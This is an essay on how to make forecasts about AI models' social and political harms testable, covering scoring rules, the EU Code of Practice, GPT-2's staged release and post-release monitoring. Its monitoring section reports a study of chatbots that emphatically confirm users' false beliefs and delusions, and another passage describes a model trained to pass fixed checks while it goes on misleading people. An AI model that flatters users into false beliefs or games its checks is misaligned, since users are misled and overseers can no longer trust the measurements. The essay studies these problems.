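Suppose a release report contains the sentence "This model may erode trust in elections". Nobody can show that this is wrong, because "may" is consistent with trust falling or not falling. The developer therefore can't learn from such sentences whether its assessors are any good.

### Rewriting a vague claim

An assessor can make a claim testable by naming the outcome, the population, the threshold, the date, the source of the data and the person who will decide whether the claim came true. The assessor can state how strongly they believe the claim by giving it a probability.

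In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model in January 2027 in a country that votes in May 2028. The assessor fears that the model will give false answers about how officials run elections, and that people who rely on it will stop trusting the vote count.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The share of people who say officials count votes accurately |
| Population | Adults in the country |
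| Threshold | A fall at least five percentage points larger among weekly users of the model than among similar non-users |
| Date | Between January 2027 and July 2028 |
| Data source | The national election study, which interviews the same people each time |
| Person who decides | A named political scientist with no financial ties to the developer |

The full claim is: "Between the January 2027 and July 2028 interviews of the national election study, the share of adults who say that officials count votes accurately will fall by at least five percentage points more among weekly users of the model than among non-users of the same age, education and party. The named political scientist will decide by 30 September 2028 whether the claim is true. If the study does not take place, the claim is void. The estimated probability that the claim is true is 8%."

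The threshold has to be larger than the noise in the survey. If the study interviews 2,000 people in each group, and three in ten change their answer in either direction between interviews, chance alone would typically move the difference between the groups by a little under two points. A threshold of one point would therefore test very little.

July 2028 is a long time to wait, so the assessor adds two claims about earlier steps in the harm pathway:

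- In June 2027 the electoral commission will put 2,000 questions about voting to the model, and more than 2% of the answers will contain an error that could cost someone their vote or falsely suggest fraud. The commission decides by 31 July 2027. Probability: 30%.
- In a national survey of adults in November 2027, at least 15% will say they have asked the model how elections work. The statistics office decides by 31 December 2027. Probability: 40%.

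The assessor should lower the 8% if both of these claims turn out to be false, because the model then gives few harmful answers and few people ask for them. If both turn out to be true, the assessor should raise it, and the developer will still have several months to correct the model before the vote.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the original sentence. If someone uses the model to forge a video of officials burning ballots, users and non-users may both see it, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the damage. The assessor would need another claim to cover this harm. Precise claims also take time to write, so it makes sense to write them only for the few harms that could change the release decision.

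Before publishing a claim, the assessor can give it to two colleagues along with several invented outcomes, and ask each separately which outcomes would make the claim true. If they disagree, the wording needs more work.

### Whether the measure captures the concept

A precise claim can still rest on a measure of the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that a high score on an AI benchmark with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

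Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI evaluators face the same difficulty as social scientists, who have spent decades measuring contested ideas such as democracy and ideology. They adapt a framework from political science that separates four levels. For trust in elections, these could be:

| Level | In the election example |
|---|---|
| Background concept, with all its meanings | Belief in an honest count, fair rules, equal access to the polls, willingness to accept defeat |
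| Systematized concept, an explicit definition | The belief that officials count votes accurately |
| Measurement instruments | The survey question, the sample, the rule for weighting answers |
| Measurements | 78% in January 2027 |

People can then argue about the definition separately from the instruments. A party official or an ordinary voter may have good reasons to say that willingness to accept defeat matters more than belief in the count, and doesn't need statistics to make that argument. Specialists can judge whether the sample is large enough. Wallach and colleagues think that AI researchers often jump from a broad idea straight to a test, which hides the definition in technical choices that outsiders can't easily dispute.

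Their example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator might define it by linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, and count how often each pattern occurs. People with disabilities who read the definition might say that it leaves out a common way of demeaning them, calling them "inspirational". Counting the listed patterns more carefully would not reveal that omission.

Wallach and colleagues also list several ways to check validity. Applied to the question about counting votes, they work roughly as follows:

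- Face validity: the question looks reasonable to people who read it.
- Content validity: the question covers the important parts of the concept. This one leaves out unfair rules and access to the polls.
- Convergent validity: the answers move together with other good measures of trust in elections.
- Discriminant validity: the answers don't simply follow something else. People whose party lost tend to trust an election less, so a fall in trust might only mean that many users of the model voted for the loser.
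- Predictive validity: the answers predict related behaviour, such as whether people vote next time.
- Hypothesis validity: the answers fit what researchers already know, for example that trust falls after a proven fraud.
- Consequential validity: using the measure has acceptable effects. A widely reported fall in trust could itself make people more suspicious.

Convergent and discriminant validity matter most when several measures are meant to capture the same concept. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematical reasoning benchmarks. If these benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate to some degree, and the pattern of correlations should distinguish them from tests of other abilities.

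The manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues have trouble with discriminant validity, because their measure of harm also counts people persuaded by a good argument. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns of two related errors. A measure may cover only the part of a skill that AI makes easier, or its scores may rise because a model writes fluently and at length, even though nobody has become more capable.

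Wallach and colleagues offer an argument and a framework, but no experiment showing that evaluators who use the framework make better decisions. They admit that adopting it would take a lot of work, and that nobody can say exactly when a measure is valid enough, but they say the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes. For a release decision, it seems reasonable to ask at least for the written definition, which takes little work to produce and lets critics see what the assessor left out.

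### Scoring forecasts

A single forecast is hard to judge, because an event with a probability of 8% should still happen about one time in twelve. Assessors therefore need a set of claims and a scoring rule, usually the Brier score. If the forecaster gives an event the probability p, that claim's score is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's score is the average over all claims, and lower is better.

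Suppose an assessment contains 20 claims and 6 of them come true.

| Forecaster | Score on each of the 6 true claims | Score on each of the 14 false claims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said 30% every time | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Said 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Said 10% every time | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The forecasters who said 50% and 10% get the same score, even though the first overestimated the risks by 20 percentage points and the second underestimated them by 20. A regulator would probably care a great deal about the difference, so an assessor should publish the forecasts along with the score.

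The forecaster who said 30% every time has the best score anyone can get by repeating one number, but those forecasts don't distinguish the claims that will come true from those that won't. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) explains that a good forecaster needs both calibration and resolution. Calibration means that events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. If a fourth forecaster gave 60% to eight claims, of which five came true, and 10% to the other twelve, of which one came true, their average score would be 0.14.

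The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest (best) when p equals q. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) gives an equivalent proof. A forecaster who wants a good score therefore has no reason to overstate or understate a risk, at least if nothing else depends on the forecast. An employee whose bonus depends on a release may have a reason to understate its risk.

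Twenty claims are too few to rank forecasters reliably. If every claim had an independent 30% chance of coming true, three or fewer would come true about 11% of the time, and a forecaster who said 10% for each would then beat one who said 30%. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) finds in simulations that, in small samples, even perfect probabilities can score worse than assigning the observed frequency to every case. Claims about one model are also rarely independent, because if hardly anyone uses the model, most predictions of harm will be wrong for the same reason.

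Some people doubt that a unique event, such as a particular election, has a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, mention Mill and Keynes among the sceptics. The reply is that every event is unique in some way, and whether it has a frequency depends on which events one groups it with. Assessors can be scored without settling this. If the claims to which an assessor gave 10% come true half the time, the assessor is poorly calibrated on either view.

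### What scores cannot show about catastrophes

The Brier score is much less informative about rare events, because it hardly distinguishes between small probabilities even when one is ten times the other. Suppose one expert gives a 1% yearly chance of a stolen national election and another gives 0.1%. Even if the first is right, there is a 90% chance that no election is stolen in ten years, and both experts will then have nearly perfect scores. If it happens once in those ten years, their average scores will still be close, at 0.098 and 0.100.

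The Brier score, where lower is better, can favour the more dangerous mistake. In an example from *The problem with the Brier score*, an event has a true probability of 10%, one forecaster says 0% and another says 25%. The forecaster who said 0% has the better expected score, 0.1 compared with about 0.11. The logarithmic score avoids this because it penalises a forecaster who gave probability p to an event that happens by −ln(p), which is infinite for a forecast of 0%. But it is sensitive to mistakes by the person who decides whether the event happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that when such mistakes occur at a constant rate, a forecaster can score better by avoiding extreme probabilities than by stating the true ones.

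A combined score for rare and common events can hide how well a forecaster predicts the rare ones. The same paper gives an example with 50 questions at even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others scores about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the others scores about 0.1, which looks better because lower scores are better. An assessor should therefore report scores for rare and common events separately.

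Forecasts also have to be checked in years without a catastrophe. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, someone who always predicts catastrophe will look wise.

Small probabilities are still worth stating carefully. Political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, says forecasters generally gained the most from precision when describing very small probabilities, and that the difference between 5% and 2% can matter a lot for policy. But that finding comes from many forecasts taken together and doesn't let anyone check a single estimate of a disaster that has never happened.

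For most social harms, it is probably better to forecast quantities that change every year. A forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* finds mid-range numerical forecasts more useful than yes-or-no questions about rare events. An assessor could forecast how many voters will ask a chatbot about polling places, or how many filings a court will receive, and learn from each result.

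### What forecasters have got right and wrong

The best evidence on forecasts of this kind comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit. In 2022 it brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on the subject and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that already have answers.

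Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. But both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Across all resolved questions, they were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

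Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Socio-political harms often involve such events or quantities too. An assessor who predicts trust in the courts should therefore compare the forecast with a straight line through earlier years' data, to see whether expert judgement made the forecast more accurate.

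Forecasters made a different mistake about a laboratory trial, overestimating how much AI would help beginners. A non-profit called Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete tasks involved in building a virus, some with AI models and the internet and others with only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. Virologists overestimated the most, though the samples were small.

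These forecasters overestimated how well people using AI would perform, while those in the 2022 tournament had underestimated how well AI would do on tests. The questions and the participants differed, and the trial used models from mid-2025, so these results don't establish a general rule. They are still a reason not to treat a forecast of test scores as a forecast of harm.

### Pooled forecasts in Europe

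Combining forecasts usually helps, because individual errors partly cancel. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports Brier scores of 0.146 for pooled superforecasters and 0.195 for pooled ordinary forecasters. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The paper also warns that forecasting questions have to be very narrow, so good scores may not carry over to broad judgements about society.

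The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires each provider to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts made jointly with other providers. In March 2026, companies that had signed the Code met to discuss how to do this. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a plan to combine the companies' estimates into an industry-wide estimate that they could update regularly.

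Suppose five companies expect to reach a tier in 8, 10, 12, 14 and 40 months. The median is 12 months, and it would stay the same if the last company said 100. A regulator could prepare for that date without knowing any company's plans. But pooling doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. If all five companies wrongly expect a shortage of chips, the pooled forecast will be wrong too, just as both groups in the tournament underestimated AI.

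Companies may also have reasons to skew their estimates, since a late date postpones scrutiny and an early one impresses investors. The AI Office, which supervises the Act's rules for these models, could keep a record of each company's estimates and give less weight to companies that have often been wrong.

The forecasts cover only capability, which is their main weakness for assessing social harms. The companies could add a few questions about use and harm to the same exercise, such as how many Europeans will get election news from a chatbot by a certain date.

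### Commitments made in advance

A forecast is more useful if somebody has committed in advance to act on it, in the form "if this indicator passes this level, we will take this action". Such a commitment is easiest to agree on before a release, when nobody knows whose product or budget will suffer. Afterwards, people who earn money from the model can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad figure.

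In the election example, the commission could repeat its check of 2,000 questions every month. The developer promises that if more than 2% of the answers contain a harmful error, then within three days it will start sending everyone who asks about voting to the commission's website. A named executive is responsible, and the measure stays in place until two checks in a row are below the limit.

The developer has to allow for false alarms. If the model's true error rate is 1.5%, a sample of 2,000 answers will show a rate above 2% about 3% of the time. Over a year of monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30%. Requiring two bad checks in a row would cut that to about 1%, but the developer would then respond to a real problem a month later. That delay may be acceptable a year before an election but not three weeks before one, so the rule should become stricter as the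 vote approaches.

The Code contains a version of this idea. Measure 7.2 requires a provider to explain to the AI Office in detail why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the provider must carry out a full new risk assessment and, under Measure 7.6, update its report. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the provider must take whatever steps are needed, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

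This requirement is among the most useful in the Code for harms that laboratories can't measure. If a provider's justification depends on few people using the model for political news, the provider could write, "Our justification no longer holds if more than five million people in any one EU country use the model for election news each week." Anyone with the usage figures could check whether use had passed that limit.

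But the Code doesn't require the conditions to be measurable. A provider could write "if misuse increases materially" and decide for itself what counts as material. It also only has to finish the update within a "reasonable amount of time". The public may never learn the conditions, because providers only have to publish summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office sees the full report and could reject vague conditions, which would probably improve the reports more than any change to the Code's text.

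The Code also requires providers to take into account the historical accuracy of similar assessments when they set a safety margin. A provider can check the accuracy of its own assessments only if it kept its earlier claims and wrote something more specific than "may" in them. If it found that harms happened twice as often as it had predicted, it would have good reason to widen the margin.

A commitment that seemed sensible when it was made may later look foolish, so a developer should be able to depart from it, but only if a named person publicly announces the departure and gives reasons. Without this requirement, developers can drop commitments too easily. For open models, the conditions have to be met before release, because the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards.

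### GPT-2

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is an early case of a company holding back a language model because it might harm society. GPT-2 could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. It didn't say how likely these harms were, how large they would be or when they would happen.

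OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse. When researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest scored 6.72. Two graduates of Brown University had also published their own copy of the full-sized model in August. Holding back only the largest version was therefore achieving very little by the autumn.

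In October 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a version of GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments for an American government consultation on health insurance in Idaho. They made up more than half of all the comments received. He then told officials about them. The demonstration showed that the feared action was possible, but Weiss was a researcher, not a malicious actor.

People still disagree about what the episode proved. Critics consider it a false alarm that brought OpenAI publicity and kept the model from researchers who wanted to study it. Defenders say that the delay gave people time to build detection tools, and that it was sensible to practise caution on a weak model before stronger ones arrived. Some think the warning was right but early, since people did use later models in influence operations and scams.

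The evidence can't settle this, partly because OpenAI's warning was about the full model, but the company looked for misuse mainly while smaller versions were available. Nobody knew how much of any misuse such a search would find, since spammers rarely say which software they use. Nobody had agreed beforehand, either, whether the warning was about GPT-2 or about language models in general.

In February 2019, OpenAI could have predicted that within a year of GPT-2's full release, two independent teams would document a campaign that used it to publish more than 10,000 items under false names. It could also have made the same prediction for any language model by the end of 2024. No campaign of that size using GPT-2 became widely known, so the first prediction would probably have failed, while the second would have had a much better chance. Critics and defenders might then have agreed that the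 warning was wrong about GPT-2 but reasonable about language models in general. They would still have disagreed about whether delaying the full release prevented any harm.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

A warning that prevents harm can look mistaken afterwards. If an assessor predicts a large campaign of fake personas, and the developer limits accounts in response and no campaign appears, critics may say that the danger was imaginary. But anyone who adopted a useless safeguard can just as easily claim that it worked.

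The assessor can reduce this problem by making two forecasts before the decision, for example a 30% chance of a campaign if the developer does nothing and a 5% chance if it limits accounts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study that collected forecasts under different capabilities and safeguards. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the study's results. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several specified abilities.

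Only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because the developer either limits accounts or doesn't. But the assessor can also make a claim about attempts, such as "The developer will block at least three groups of more than 50 fake personas before the election". If the developer blocks none and investigators find none elsewhere, the original 30% estimate was probably too high. Where delay does little harm, the developer can introduce the limits in randomly chosen regions first and compare them with the rest.

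### Harms slower than the forecast

A loss of trust in the courts might take 20 years, and few assessors will wait that long to check their estimate. Claims that can be checked sooner help only if the assessor says beforehand how the result would change the long-term estimate.

Suppose an assessor gives a 40% chance that AI is starting a long decline in trust. A specified rise in court delays within two years has a 60% chance if the decline is under way and a 20% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the assessor should move to 67% if delays rise that much and to 25% if they don't. If the rise were equally likely in both cases, the assessor could check for it within two years but would learn nothing about the decline.

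Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for something similar. The median forecaster put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded in a repeat of the trial, 0.7% if 25% succeeded and 1.3% if half did. The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together after they learned the real results. People who disagree about a distant harm can therefore sometimes agree on how to interpret earlier evidence.

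Testing judgements this way has a limit. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks by 2100. A good two-year record is a reason to trust someone's next two-year forecast, but apparently little reason to trust their view of the century.

### No world without AI to compare

Even a precise forecast can come true for reasons unrelated to the model. If trust falls by five points after a model is released, the cause may be a recession or a corruption scandal, and nobody can rerun the year without the model to check.

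An assessor can at best put the comparison into the claim and fix the method before seeing the data. In the earlier tribunal example, the assessor could have predicted in 2024 that appeals written by claimants would grow at least 30 percentage points faster than those written by caseworkers, who are not allowed to use AI. The actual difference was 50 points, so the prediction would have been correct. A critic could still argue that the two groups would have diverged without AI, but not that the assessor had picked the comparison afterwards to get the desired result.

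It helps if the developer's assessor and an outside sceptic agree from the start on the comparison group, the threshold and who decides, and if each writes down how much the result would change their mind. If no result would change either person's mind, there is little point in collecting the data.

### Indicators that become targets

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. For example, a developer could train its model to answer all of the commission's 2,000 questions correctly, while the model went on misleading people who phrased their questions differently. This can happen without any bad intention, since engineers fix the errors they can see.

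The same could happen with manipulation. If a regulator set a limit on how often a model appeals to guilt or fear, developers would train those appeals away, but the model might learn to persuade with invented statistics instead.

The commission can make this harder by writing new questions every month and keeping them secret until after the check. It can also pair an indicator that the developer can easily influence, such as the error rate, with one that the developer can't, such as the number of people who go to the wrong polling place. If the error rate falls to almost zero but just as many voters go to the wrong place, either the questions no longer represent what people ask or the model was never the main cause.

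Changing the questions makes it harder to compare one year with another. The commission could keep a few hundred questions the same from year to year, never publish them, and have an outside body put them to the model through ordinary accounts. The developer would still receive the questions among millions of others, but wouldn't know which ones to prepare for.

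## Checking the judgement after release

After a model is released, an assessor can compare the estimates made before release with how people use it. Gathering evidence on a model's use and effects after release is called post-market monitoring. Developers, journalists, pollsters and outside researchers each hold part of that evidence.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 on the problems of monitoring AI systems in use. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*, NIST distinguishes six kinds of monitoring, from checking that a system still works to studying its large-scale effects on society. NIST found few ways for organisations to share information about incidents and no widely accepted standards for monitoring tools.

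### Monitoring duties in Europe

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, whose drafting Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led, requires providers to monitor their models (Measure 3.5). They must gather information that could show that a systemic risk has become unacceptable or that their report to the AI Office needs an update. If a provider runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model there too.

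The Code lists 11 example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, regular talks with affected groups, watching public forums for patterns of use, and privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs. Providers must take the list into account but don't have to use any particular method. A provider could therefore collect complaints without ever analysing conversations, although the AI Office might not accept that as "appropriate" monitoring.

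The AI Office seems to want monitoring to draw on more than complaints. CADE reports that, at a meeting on 17 July 2026, the Office presented ways that data on real use could support monitoring and add to tests done before release. Neither of CADE's two accounts of the meeting mentions a new duty to collect or share such data.

### Analysing conversations

A developer's most informative evidence is users' conversations with its chatbot. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and few would want the company's staff to read those conversations. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio, in which language models read the conversations and analysts see summaries of large groups of them.

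For *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions applied Clio to 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

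The analysis has four stages:

1. A small model discards conversations that are clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model rates each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Letting a wrong statistic pass is mild, while confirming a user's delusion about a government plot is severe.
3. The larger model writes a short description of what the user and the chatbot did.
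4. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group without quoting anyone word for word.

Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. The chatbot usually agreed emphatically with what the user already suspected, rather than inventing something itself, and the user built on that agreement.

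The rates varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on society and culture, but in under 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of use. Because software conversations lower the overall average, an assessor worried about elections should ask for the rate among political conversations.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, because people seldom return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong.

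The ratings are less certain. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard because the main finding concerns the top level of four. The 0.076% rated severe amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If the model had wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, 750 of those would be errors. The researchers say their method gives a broad picture rather than a precise measurement.

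The first stage also discards conversations in which the user has malicious intent, so this analysis would not include the consultant with 200 fake residents. An assessor needs threat reports for that kind of case.

### Ratings and trends

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. This is a problem for user feedback, the Code's first example of monitoring, because people who enjoy being agreed with have no reason to complain. Users were less approving when they had acted on the advice and regretted it.

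User ratings can also influence training. Developers often train a chatbot with a preference model, which scores possible answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and had one of Anthropic's preference models choose among up to 32 answers to each. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random, so it did little to encourage or correct the problem.

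The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations that long. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They could not say why, since new models came out at about that time, but the people who gave ratings may also have changed.

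One of their possible explanations is that better models make fewer simple mistakes, so fewer of the rated conversations are complaints about them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 400 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model halves those complaints, 800 rated conversations remain, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 6.25% even though there are still only 50.

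Anthropic deserves credit for publishing unflattering results and for releasing its prompts so that other developers can run the same analysis. But its own model rated the conversations, and outsiders cannot repeat the study on the same data because the company holds it.

### From a rate to a harm

Rates like these are easy to misread in either direction. If a developer finds one severe case in 10,000 conversations, the rate sounds negligible, but for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day it means 10,000 severe cases a day, which sounds like an emergency. Neither number measures how many people came to harm. The developer has to follow up to find that out.

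| Invented follow-up | Number per day |
|---|---|
| Conversations rated severe | 10,000 |
| Rated correctly, according to human reviewers (75%) | 7,500 |
| Different people, at three conversations each | 2,500 |
| People who did something harmful within a month (8%) | 200 |
| People who would not have done it anyway | 75 |

The last row comes from comparing these users with similar people who had no such conversation, 5% of whom also did something harmful. Subtracting that 5% leaves 3% of 2,500, or 75 people. If the rating model detects only half of all severe conversations, and the ones it misses are similar to those it detects, the true figure is 150.

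That is far below 10,000, but 75 people a day is still more than 27,000 cases a year. The follow-up relies on users who agree to answer questions, and those in the worst trouble may not reply.

### Incident reports

Incident reports start from a harm and work backwards, so they give more direct evidence of consequences than a count of risky conversations. The OECD's monitor collects incidents from news stories, while reporting forms and hotlines collect them from the people involved. A single well-documented report can prove that a harm pathway works from beginning to end.

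Counts of reports are much less useful because they usually lack a denominator, such as the number of users. If one chatbot has 30 reported incidents and 300 million users, and another has 10 reported incidents and 20 million users, the second has five times as many reported incidents per user, despite its lower count.

Under-reporting is worse for socio-political harms than for most others. A company that loses its files to ransomware notices at once, but someone who missed an election because a chatbot gave the wrong deadline may blame her own memory. Someone whom a chatbot has successfully manipulated doesn't know there is anything to report.

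Legal definitions also limit what companies report. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Giving voters the wrong deadline might qualify because it affects the right to vote, but no one could report a slow decline in trust, because it doesn't happen on a particular date.

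To make reporting easier, the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also warns that information about the causes of an incident is often scattered or overwritten by the time a provider learns of the incident, so providers need to keep records beforehand.

NIST is working on the same problem in the United States. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its guidance after a workshop on responding to AI incidents, in which more than 400 people took part. One part of the update would cover cybersecurity, and a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunction.

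### What developers cannot see

Each developer sees only the activity on its own platform. If a group divides 200 fake personas evenly among five companies' models, each company sees 40, and an alarm set at 50 never goes off. The companies would have to share information to find the group, which raises questions about privacy and competition.

Developers have no record of how people use open models they have downloaded, which can make a safeguard look more effective than it is. When a developer starts closing suspicious accounts, some of the users will move to a downloaded model. The developer's count of misuse then falls, although the public may face as many fake personas as before.

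Surveys can measure some of this, since a pollster can ask about every chatbot a person uses, including downloaded ones. Surveys also count people, while developers mostly count conversations and accounts. A statistics office or university can run a survey without any company's permission.

Surveys are nearly useless for rare harms. In a sample of 2,000 adults, a harm that affects one person in 10,000 would produce 0.2 cases on average, while 20 false cases would appear if 1% of respondents ticked the wrong box. Surveys work better for common behaviour, such as asking a chatbot about candidates. An assessor can use the share of voters who do this to correct an estimate of reach. Surveys also miss influence that respondents didn't notice.

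### Outside researchers

A developer that monitors its own model chooses what to count and where to set the threshold for "severe", and it has a financial stake in the result. The Code therefore requires providers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The exemption for models about as safe as a reference model applies here too.

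These are good terms, but they give access to the model, not to records of how people use it. An outsider can test whether the chatbot gives false voting dates but can't find out how many voters asked about them. The Code's examples do include support for academic studies of a model's effects, so a provider could share more if it wanted to.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators have less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. In September 2026, six large companies pledged at the White House to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the pledge is voluntary. More outside testing would not by itself solve the problem of external validity. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that this problem is very difficult.

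### Field tests and the ARIA programme

In a field test, people use a system in realistic conditions. NIST set up the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme to find out what happens when people use AI regularly in such conditions. It combines three levels of testing: fixed prompts, red teaming, and field tests with ordinary users.

Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The testers looked for spoiler-free information about a television series, planned meals around dietary needs, or planned a trip. Spoilers stood in for dangerous or private information that a system should withhold.

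NIST's pilot report (2025) gives example scores for three applications on a scale up to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. NIST warns against comparing scores across different applications and tasks.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

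The fixed prompts suggested less risk than the field test for A and B, and much more for C. The three levels used different questions, so the exact sizes of these gaps mean little. But an assessor who had seen only the fixed prompts would have worried too little about A and B and too much about C.

Annotators also found some conversations hard to judge. In 111 of 741 initial judgements, they could not tell whether an application had broken its rules, even though the rules were about recipes, travel and television. Political manipulation would presumably be harder to judge.

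ARIA's field test is still like a laboratory evaluation in that NIST recruited the testers and told them what to do. So it cannot show who would seek out a system, or what happens to a court after a year of using one.

NIST published the pilot report in November 2025. In June 2026, its *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* (ARIA) page still listed materials only from the pilot. On 18 September 2026, NIST published a manual on planning ARIA-style evaluations. A month earlier, it had released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 6 October.

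NIST therefore seems to be moving from running such tests to helping others run them. This could lead to many more field tests, but the organisations running them will also decide what to publish. ARIA is not a certification programme, as GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* points out, so a bad score would not keep a product off the market.

### The precedent of the Digital Services Act

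The EU already makes some companies assess their effects on public life and lets outsiders check the result. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks every year, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. They must also reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and publish the assessments. Approved researchers can request data from them. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

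The large platforms published their first assessments in late 2024. A network of European civil-society groups reviewed them in March 2025 and found that the platforms wrote mostly about harmful posts by users and much less about their own design, such as the systems that recommend posts. The platforms listed many safeguards but gave little data on whether these worked. The groups also saw little sign that the platforms had consulted the people most at risk. The groups campaign on digital rights and are not neutral, but any reader can check whether the assessments contain the data.

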